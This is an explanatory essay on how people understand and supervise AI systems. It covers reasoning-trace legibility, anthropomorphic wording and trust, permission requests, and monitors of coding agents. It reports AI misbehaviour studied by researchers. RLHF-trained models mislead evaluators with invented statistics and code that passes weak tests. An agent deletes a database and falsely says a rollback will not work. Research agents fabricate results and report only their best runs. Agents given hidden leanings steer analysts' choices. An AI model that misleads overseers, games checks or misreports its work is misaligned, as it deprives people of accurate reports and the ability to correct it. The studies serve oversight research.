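### Whether weaker models can use today's traces

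Few existing models had training of this kind. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how useful 12 downloadable models' traces are to weaker ones. They collected 84,396 traces on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Taking problems that the stronger models had solved, they gave two small models more and more of each trace and recorded when the small models could reach the right answer:

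transfer utility = the small models' accuracy, averaged over all the lengths of trace they received

Accurate models don't necessarily produce traces that weaker models can use, but some of them do. Of the 12 models Roytburg and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate (81%) but came 11th for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, came first, and DeepSeek-R1, the fourth, came third. The researchers conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility, and they report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, presumably from a finer breakdown of the data. But the published ranks for the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be chance.

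Longer traces tended to be more useful to the small models, which limits what we can learn about people from the measure. The model in second place averaged 5,716 tokens per trace, or several thousand words. A small model can process that in seconds, but a person given Kirchner's 45 seconds could not get past the first page.

Transfer utility also predicted how well a small model could supervise a larger one, at least in mathematics. When a small model flagged traces as containing errors, it was right more often for models with high transfer utility (a rank correlation of 0.90 with planted errors). In science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for trace length. They suggest that a weak model can recheck algebra from the trace but can't recheck a chemistry fact it never learned, and the same is probably true of people.

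Planted errors can also make supervision look easier than it is. The small model scored 0.83 out of 1 overall at catching errors the researchers had planted in GPT-OSS-120B's traces, but 0.47 at catching errors GPT-OSS-120B had made itself. For DeepSeek-R1's traces, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.85.

Roytburg and colleagues left out the main commercial models because the developers show outsiders only summaries of the models' reasoning traces. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that a supervisor reading it was less able to detect problems.

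### When approval is the reward

Developers could instead train models on what people find clear and convincing. Most chatbots are already trained this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to score well with the second. This training may also make wrong answers more convincing.

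Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
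|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Imitated ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Imitated ratings of chatbots in general | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their outputs more often. The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed the simple tests the students wrote.

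Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question these figures in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and found major bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen's percentages are therefore no longer good evidence of how much ordinary training makes models misleading, though one failed replication doesn't show that it never does.

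There is other evidence that a solution can win approval without being correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for its score from the verifier, a small model, regardless of whether the solution was right. They kept training until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, although this didn't work against some of the larger verifiers in later rounds. When human contractors judged the solutions, their accuracy didn't change significantly from round to round, but Kirchner and colleagues say that this pilot study had design flaws.

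The usual reply to the objection is that the outcome depends on what developers reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only truly correct answers and programs in a further experiment, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people much less often, though these runs may have had some of the same bugs. On the passage questions, people often said they were unsure, because nothing in the training had improved the explanations. Kirchner's method rewards both correctness and clarity, so it avoids training a model to give convincing wrong answers or correct answers that people can't understand.

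But this training requires developers to know the correct answers. They can look up the answers to school mathematics problems, but they can't look up what led a model to an answer unless researchers planted the cause. And when Sivakumaran and colleagues trained a model to mention planted hints, it became no more faithful on their other tests. For now, this kind of training works best where people can already check the answer, and it does much less for people who need a faithful explanation, like the woman whose bank refused her a loan.

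### New words for what machines do

"Panicked" was a misleading word for what Lemkin's agent did, but he would have learned almost nothing from a more neutral one, such as "malfunctioned". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words. Because they take people and machines to have different concepts, they treat understanding AI as a communication problem. People would use some of the new words to teach machines precise human concepts, and others to learn concepts that machines already have.

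They argue that a useful new word must be general enough to reuse but specific enough to have a precise meaning. Suppose engineers found that an agent often treated an empty search result as proof that there was no data to lose, and called this "blanking". The word would apply to files, inboxes and databases, and operators would know what to watch for. "Error" would be too general, and a record of the network's activity during one deletion would be too specific.

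"Blanking" has a fault too, because it may suggest a person whose mind has gone blank. A word with no such associations would be safer, but harder to remember. People may also stop making the effort to learn new terms. Kempton's informant Bill had forgotten the better theory of his thermostat within seven months, even though it needed no new vocabulary. Someone who supervises agents all day has more reason to learn a dozen new words than someone using Copilot to plan a day out.

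As a proof of concept, Hewitt and colleagues created one new word that controls the length of a model's responses and another that makes them more varied. People already understand length and variety, so the researchers were teaching human concepts to a machine. Kim had already worked with another group on the harder problem of teaching a machine's concepts to people.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

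AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that the program used and people did not. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant to it.

They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which they could write as a list of numbers, v. To find one, they solved:

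minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping this sum small makes most of the numbers zero, which removes irrelevant information. The constraints could cover a sequence of positions, so the method could find concepts behind plans as well as single moves. The method used both AlphaZero's network and its look-ahead search. It would miss any concept the network represents in a more complicated way.

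Schut and colleagues then kept only the concepts that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and that another AI program could learn and use. They turned these concepts into chess puzzles with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions.

In one position, most players would capture with a rook and continue their attack on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed ideas about which principles apply in a given position, and that AlphaZero combines them more freely.

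Four leading grandmasters tried to solve the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and were tested again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans.

Four grandmasters are a very small sample, and a before-and-after comparison can't by itself show what they learned. They may have grasped the concepts or just become used to this kind of puzzle. Learning only to distrust the obvious move would also have improved their results.

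The study doesn't test new words either. Schut and colleagues say that teaching such concepts may require new language, but they avoided this by relying on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples. The results give some support to the premise that people can learn a machine's concepts, at least if they are among the best in the world at the task. They don't show that an ordinary user could learn one from a word and a definition.

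Chess is also unusually well suited to this experiment. Centuries of recorded games show what people already know, so researchers can tell which concepts are new. Strong programs can check whether a move is good, and ratings measure the skill of both people and machines. In medicine, by comparison, a doctor may wait years to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and no complete record shows what doctors already know.

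AlphaZero is also so strong that its moves can serve as the correct answers. The grandmasters' test measured simulatability, but anyone who learned to predict AlphaZero's moves would also play better chess. With most machines, predicting what the machine will do and doing its task well are separate skills. Someone who knew exactly why Lemkin's agent deleted the database might be able to predict the next deletion, but would have learned nothing about managing a database.

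## Whether human-like wording makes people trust machines too much

Some critics want designers to drop words like "thinking", and some researchers want to coin new words. Both worry that human-like wording makes people trust machines more than they should. An experiment can test this causal claim by giving two groups the same answers from the same machine, some right and some wrong, and changing only the wording. If human-like wording causes over-reliance, the group that gets it will accept more of the wrong answers.

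Few experiments isolate the effect of human-like wording, partly because "human-like" covers several things at once. For example, a health chatbot called Doctor Joy might write "I'm worried about that cough", ask about the user's weekend and convince him that it cares. It would differ from a plain symptom checker in its name, its first-person and emotional wording, its conversational manner, and the user's belief that it has a mind. If he trusted it more than the symptom checker, any of these four differences could be the reason.

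### The name "Autopilot"

The best evidence on names concerns driver-assistance systems in cars. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Each driver was asked about two names, chosen at random from five that carmakers were using for these systems. All five systems could steer and control speed but needed an attentive driver. The drivers heard only the names, with no maker or description, and said what they thought would be safe to do while each system was on.

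IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of people asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its system, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "Traffic Jam Assist". Six percent thought they could take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. About 800 people answered questions about each name, too many for chance to explain a gap of 15 points, and because the names were assigned at random, the name itself caused the difference. Autopilot and three of the other systems warned drivers who took their hands off the wheel, while Cadillac's Super Cruise used a camera to monitor their eyes instead.

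The survey recorded beliefs, mostly of people who had never driven such a car, so it doesn't show what drivers do. Many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot by 2018, and some of the effect may come from its reputation. The name "Autopilot" also isn't human-like, because it compares the car to the machine that keeps an airliner on course. The survey is good evidence that a name can change what people expect of a machine, but it provides little evidence about the effect of human-like names.

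California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. The judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). According to Electrek (2026), the ruling described Tesla's naming as part of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

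In December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla stopped using the name in its Californian marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the company's licences. Tesla had already renamed its other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla also sued to reverse the order. It argued in a filing quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they do not make the car autonomous. Tesla also complained that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026).

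Tesla's complaint has some merit on the question of cause. The IIHS survey can't settle that question, because its respondents heard the name without any of the warnings a buyer sees. But the DMV could object to more than the name, because Tesla's website had also made a claim about what the car can do, describing trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

### Human-like descriptions of products

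Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested human-like wording more directly. They invented eight pairs of AI products, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote two short pitches for each product. One pitch avoided human-like wording. The other used one of four kinds:

- words for thinking, such as "know" and "believe"
- words for acting, such as "monitor" and "choose"
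- biological metaphors, such as "neurons"
- words for communicating, such as "tell"

The 954 participants saw every pair, with one product described in human-like wording and the other in plain wording. They chose the one they would trust more for themselves, the one they thought would give its users better output, or both.

Participants chose the human-like pitch in 51.0% of the choices about personal trust and 50.9% of those about output. If we treat the choices as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 49.6% to 52.4%, so a large general effect is very unlikely.

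Some products did show an effect. In the first of two studies, pitches that used words for thinking to describe recommender systems and personal assistants won 56.5% of the choices about personal trust. In the second study, Inie and colleagues used the words for thinking to describe tutors and shopping aids instead, and the advantage disappeared (49.8%). The human-like pitches for recommenders and assistants now used words for acting, and they still won about 55%. The preference had stayed with the products when the words changed. For drones, people in the first study preferred the plain pitch. A few of these differences may be due to chance, since the researchers made dozens of comparisons.

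The study is strong evidence that human-like descriptions do not always win people's trust. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance, because participants never used the products or saw them make mistakes. Many participants also distrusted both products, but the survey gave them no way to reject both, so they picked the one that would do less harm if it failed.

### "I'm not sure, but"

People may react differently to wording in the answers themselves. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. Impersonal hedges like "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

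The more human-like phrase made people trust the machine less, and they did better as a result. This does not establish that "I" works better than "it", because one effect can be statistically significant while another falls just short, even when the two are nearly the same size.

How sure the machine sounds seems to matter much more than whether it says "I". *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase. These are some of the figures from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024):

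| Phrase | Grammatical form | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | First person | 4% |
| "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" | Impersonal | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | First person | 52% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | First person | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | First person | 92% |
| "With high certainty it's" | Impersonal | 92% |

Each experiment had only 25 people, so one person changes a result by 4 percentage points. Even so, the first-person phrases cover nearly the whole range, and the impersonal ones match their highest and lowest results. The results for "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which a designer could easily treat as interchangeable, differ by eight people.

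The 4% figures also show how a hedge can cause under-reliance. "I'm not sure" was the most common hedge that the chat models in the study generated. Suppose a system attaches it to 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and its users would get only 45 right by themselves. If they ignore every hedged answer, they get 15 fewer right than if they had relied on them all. Impersonal wording such as "It's impossible to say for sure" would have the same effect, because it also sounds more doubtful than the system's accuracy justifies.

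*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which people accepted or rejected an AI's suggested moves on a board. Hedged descriptions reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 20.7 percentage points compared with unhedged ones, though the difference was barely significant (p = .049). Hedging also made the AI seem much less confident. When people could see the board, they made decisions of similar quality, and the AI seemed as confident as before. This supports the third view's emphasis on checking, because people who could see the board did not need the AI to sound doubtful.

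Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers based on Kim's experiment, suggests using first-person hedges to reduce over-reliance. It warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with a system's actual users. None of these experiments tested emotional words like "panicked", or the "thinking" and "reflecting" labels that Lack and colleagues object to.

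### A conversational manner

A chatbot can avoid emotional words and still have a chatty style. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment on conversational style by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. Their 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

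People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar think conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. The researchers controlled the style, so it probably caused the difference. McVerry's article for Penn State does not give the size of the effect, and it is unclear which part of the style was responsible. Sundar mentions that a chatbot's answers seem tailored to the user's question, but a search engine could give that impression without sounding human.

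People reported how credible they found the chatbot, but they had no decision to make about their health. Every answer it gave was false, so anything that made people more suspicious looked like an improvement. If a conversational style also makes true health advice more credible, it could do more good than harm in an assistant that is usually right.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more sceptical. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it, some could click if they wanted to, and some had neither an icon nor a button. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those given the choice did so. Those who chose to click may have been more suspicious already. The people who had to click provide a fairer test, but McVerry's article does not report their results separately. The icon's weak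 effect still matters because many products rely on small print saying that the AI can make mistakes.

### Believing that a machine has a mind

People trust self-driving cars more when the cars have a name, a gender and a voice, according to experiments cited in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025). These features might make a car seem more intelligent, more capable of feeling, or both. Colombatto and colleagues wanted to know which of these beliefs is associated with trust.

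Researchers asked 410 Americans to rate how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. The mental state ratings formed two groups, intelligence (such as memory, planning and reasoning) and experience (such as happiness, fear and guilt). On scales of 1 to 100, ChatGPT averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

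People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took more of its advice. Each extra 10 points for intelligence went with roughly 3 points more switching to its advice. People who thought it more capable of feeling took slightly less advice. So did those who thought it more conscious (a correlation of −0.10), and a Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against a positive relationship. Yet people who thought it more conscious reported trusting it *more* in general (a correlation of 0.25). Measuring only reported trust would have suggested that people who believe a chatbot is conscious are more likely to follow its advice. Colombatto and colleagues mention earlier research in which human-likeness also affected people's reported trust more than their behavior.

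These are correlations, because the researchers did not change anyone's beliefs. It seems unlikely that taking a lot of advice made people think better of ChatGPT, since those who took the quiz before rating its intelligence gave about the same ratings as those who took it afterward. Enthusiasm for new technology could still explain both the high ratings and the switching.

The extra switching hardly changed people's final scores, because the advice was right 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as their own first answers. People whose adviser was more accurate than average did not take significantly more of its advice.

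The results fit Lack and colleagues' argument that people defer to a machine only if they think it knows more than they do. They also suggest that different kinds of human-like wording could have different effects. "I've considered all your symptoms" might make a chatbot seem more intelligent and so increase reliance on it, while "I'm worried about you" might not. The study did not test those sentences, and the pattern could change with the task. Someone asking for advice about a failing marriage may care more about whether the adviser seems to have feelings than someone asking for the population of Colombia.

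### Numbers and icons

Upol Ehsan and colleagues found in *The Who in XAI* that removing human-like wording does not solve most of the problem of misplaced trust, which suggests that such wording is not the main cause. They showed people three robots doing the same task. One gave reasons in ordinary English, one only announced its next action, and one displayed only numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible action was. The researchers did not explain what the numbers meant.

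People without a background in AI took the numbers as a sign of intelligence, even though they could not understand them. People who had studied AI also put too much faith in the numbers, partly because they assumed they could use them to work out what the robot was doing. The study measured how people perceived the robots, not whether they relied on them. But a display with no pronouns, emotions or conversation made people think a robot was clever.

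People can also fail to understand machine-like messages. In a second study, IIHS showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes. A small steering-wheel icon on the dashboard was green while the car was steering itself and grey when it had stopped steering. Half the participants had a short lesson on the icons first. Most of those without the lesson struggled to tell when the steering was inactive. Many of those who had the lesson noticed, but often couldn't explain why it had stopped. With or without the lesson, most people struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the system to detect.

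A driver who overlooks the grey icon relies on the car to steer when it isn't steering. This mistake is as dangerous as anything in the "Autopilot" survey, and it involves no human-like wording.

### "I decided" and "the system selected"

Suppose an agent has deleted a table of old customer records from a company's database. It could report this in any of these ways:

- "I decided to delete the old customer table."
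- "The system selected the old customer table for deletion."
- "The agent deleted the table customers_old (1,206 rows) at 14:02. No backup exists."

None of these experiments compared the three wordings, and a comparison would have to be large. If people accepted 50% of the inaccurate reports in one wording and 45% in another, researchers would need about 1,560 judgments of inaccurate reports per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

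Until someone does this, there is little reason to expect much from changing "I" to "the system". The experiments that measured how people acted on different phrases found large effects from how sure the machine sounded, and no clear effect from the pronoun. The first two reports are also similar in meaning. Inie and colleagues count "choose" as human-like wording, and "selected" means much the same, so both reports suggest that the agent weighed the options. Readers can't learn from either report whether they can get the data back.

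The third report is better because he can check it. It also names the agent, whereas "The table was deleted" would leave him wondering whether a colleague had done it. "I" would also leave it unclear who acted in a log that several people and agents share.

A plainly worded report can still be false. Lemkin's agent used no emotional language when it wrongly reported that a rollback would not work. A precise time and row count may make a false report more convincing, as the robot's numbers did for Ehsan's participants. A program should therefore fill in these figures from the database's records, rather than leaving the model to generate them.

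Someone who wants to predict the next deletion needs to know more than what happened. If the agent follows a rule, the report can state it, for example "The agent deletes tables that nobody has used for 90 days". That sentence would help them as much as an account of the agent's beliefs and goals would, and they could check it against the settings.

Doubts should be just as specific. "I'm not sure this was safe" might make him distrust the whole report, even the parts that are right. "I did not check whether other programs use this table" shows him what to look at, and "The agent did not check" would work just as well.

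## What operators understand when they supervise agents

An operator is the person who directs, approves or supervises an automated system. Aviation researchers have studied operators for decades, and a two-digit number may have been decisive in one of their best-known cases.

### Two digits on the way to Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile while approaching Strasbourg. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board. The aircraft had been descending at about 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times as fast as the approach required.

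The crew had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. Pilots used the same knob to set the descent angle and the vertical speed, and pressed a separate button to switch between them. In angle mode, the window showed the planned descent as −3.3. In vertical-speed mode, it showed hundreds of feet per minute, so a pilot who forgot to press the button could dial in −33, mistake it for the planned angle, and set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute.

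The French investigators never proved that this happened. They thought the crew had probably confused the modes or selected the wrong value. They could not rule out a fault in the control panel but considered it unlikely. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speeds with four digits, and −3300 is much harder to mistake for −3.3.

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of a device but is wrong in its current mode. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued that such errors change as automation gains more modes and starts switching between them by itself. A pilot can then go wrong without touching anything, by failing to notice that the aircraft has changed mode.

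The pilot would have had no trouble reading "−33" in the window, but he could still have been wrong about what the aircraft would do, because that depended on the mode as well as the number.

A coding agent can run the same command to empty a table of orders on a test copy, where it does no harm, or on the live database, where it deletes real orders. Many agents also have several modes, such as one that only makes plans, one that asks before risky actions and one that acts without asking. An operator who wrongly thinks the agent is working on a copy, or will ask before it deletes anything, can understand every message and still lose data.

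### What people approve

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests between June and August 2026. They then surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of what agents do as partial or absent. In the survey, 73.0% of respondents claimed full understanding and only 0.9% claimed none. The interviews are probably more reliable, because people had to talk about what they understood instead of choosing an answer. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". In the survey, 62.6% also doubted whether agents were doing what the agents claimed to be doing, which seems inconsistent with full understanding.

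Fewer than half of those surveyed (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and some interviewees blamed the number of requests. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since an attentive person would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe.

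Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Most would never allow access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%), and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. These rules are sensible, but they can conflict. If a project folder contains a file of passwords, a request to read the folder is also a request for sensitive data. An operator who sorts requests into reading and writing may approve it without realising that it exposes the passwords.

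Setting rules in advance may not help operators stop an agent from overreaching. In an experiment by Yan that Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote rules about which consequences to allow. The rules stopped fewer of the overreaching actions than either of the other methods did. People who wrote rules mostly chose "ask" and then approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked, so a permission request can fail even when it reaches the right person at the right time.

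*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 to find out whether people who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

This gap matters because some actions leave no trace in the code. A developer can inspect every line an agent wrote without learning that it read a secret key. But the "at least one type" criterion is easy to meet. The 61% would include someone who approves requests to list files without checking them but studies every deletion, and she may be using her time well.

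Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more requests, so the result does not show that warnings make people careless. But it also does not support the idea that knowing about the danger is enough to ensure close review. The sample calls for some caution too, because Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them for being completed suspiciously quickly.

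Experienced users may have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users were more likely both to turn on automatic approval and to interrupt the agent. In Salerno's survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents while the agents were working, and 52.3% said they checked the result at the end.

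The operator's reply can be as ambiguous as the request. If she refuses a command that deletes a folder, she may mean "not with that command" or "do not delete the folder". An agent that acts on the first meaning may look for another way to delete the folder. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish refusing one action from ruling out an approach. They also want requests to show whether an action is reversible. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may just be tired.

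### What reports leave out

Permission requests cover only some of an agent's decisions. Anthropic used a classifier to work out who made each meaningful decision in Claude Code sessions. Anthropic estimated that people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change or which commands to run. Operators have to follow the work closely or rely on the agent's report to learn about decisions they weren't asked to approve.

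A decision an agent makes about how to carry out a plan can change what the result means. Suppose an agent is building a program that marks answers, and decides that the program should accept answers similar in meaning to the correct one instead of requiring an exact match. The scores will go up, and anyone who sees only the scores will think the answers have improved.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models could find such choices for the operator. (They are a different group from the developers of ReFIne.) Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts:

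- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a description of some software but left the software alone. The monitoring model had to find important behaviour that the description no longer mentioned, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions.
- In SilentSwap, they made five changes to each program so that it no longer did what its description promised, while all the existing tests still passed.
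- In FeedbackTrace, they took 100 real coding sessions and cut each one off just before the user objected to something. In one example, the agent's clean-up risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

Eight models acted as monitors. On the real sessions, none scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures. On SilentSwap, the best score was 0.73, and three of the models scored below 0.3 on every measure when they worked directly from the original material.

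The monitors usually did better when Sun and colleagues organised the material first. For the coding sessions, their program grouped the log into demands, actions and responses, and linked each item to its source. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's scores on the real sessions by 0.10 to 0.12, but GPT-5.6 Sol's by only 0.01 to 0.06.

FeedbackTrace contains only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. It can't include the choices that most need a monitor, which are the ones no user noticed. Even a perfect score on the real sessions wouldn't show that a monitor catches those choices.

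SilentSwap also shows how a true report can mislead. "All tests pass" would be accurate for all of its altered programs, but a reader who took it to mean that the program does what its description promises would be seriously mistaken, and nothing in the sentence would reveal the error.

Careful readers may not be able to find the missing choices in a finished report either. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents given different personas often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in line with the beliefs they had been given. Yet 86% of the reports passed an independent review by AI, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. Each analysis could be defensible, so the reviewers weren't necessarily careless, but they could not see from one report how easily another reasonable choice would have reversed its conclusion.

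Some agents have also failed to disclose practices that no researcher would defend. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* describes tests by Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues on two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. Both made up results when experiments went badly, and both ran experiments several times but reported only the best outcome. Shah said it took "a lot of sleuthing" to discover this. His team wants such tools to keep logs of what they tried, what failed and what they reported.

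### Advice with a hidden lean

Anthropic estimates that people make most of the planning decisions, but an agent may have persuaded them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how far agents sway such decisions. It recruited 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending it.

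The analysts had to make four choices along the way. Both options were defensible each time. For each choice, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, and gave it hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. The agent was not to distort the data, and it was to change its position if the data clearly went against it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the results for each choice:

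| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms, or compare how farms changed over time | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those in the programme | 81% |
| How to weight farms | By production, or all equally | 90% |

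On average, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so the analysts' own preferences can't explain the difference.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had taken a side before the agent argued for one switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce this effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

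The agent's effect on the final recommendation is much less certain. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the main analysis gave p = .069 even with a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the usual two-sided test. By the time they made their recommendation, the analysts could compare their estimate with the cooperative board's target, a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

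But the earlier choices had helped produce that estimate. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme using only the options the agent had favoured. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests the agent could influence the recommendation without winning any argument about it.

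Afterwards, 52% of the analysts who answered the survey rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had swayed those who felt the recommendation was theirs about as much as it had swayed those who credited the agent.

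The 15% figure is less damning than it sounds. An analyst who has to justify using yield per hectare will naturally give reasons for using it, and need not mention who suggested them. If the argument convinced her, it is now her reason too. But the figure does show that a manager can't tell from such explanations how much an agent influenced the work.

This is closer to a mode error than to over-reliance in the usual sense, because neither option was wrong. An analyst who reads "I'd use yield per hectare" will probably assume that the agent weighed both options and found this one better. The agent could argue honestly and clearly for either option, but it would have argued for the other one if the coin had landed differently.

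The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) discusses the trial's limitations, and UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* lists the strengthened preferences and the use of a single task as limitations. Everyday agents may argue less firmly, so the 86% should not be read as how often experts defer to them. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

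The trial also doesn't show that analysts would do better without an agent. Of the 11 who chose to work alone, six made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 had less experience on average, which may explain some of the difference.

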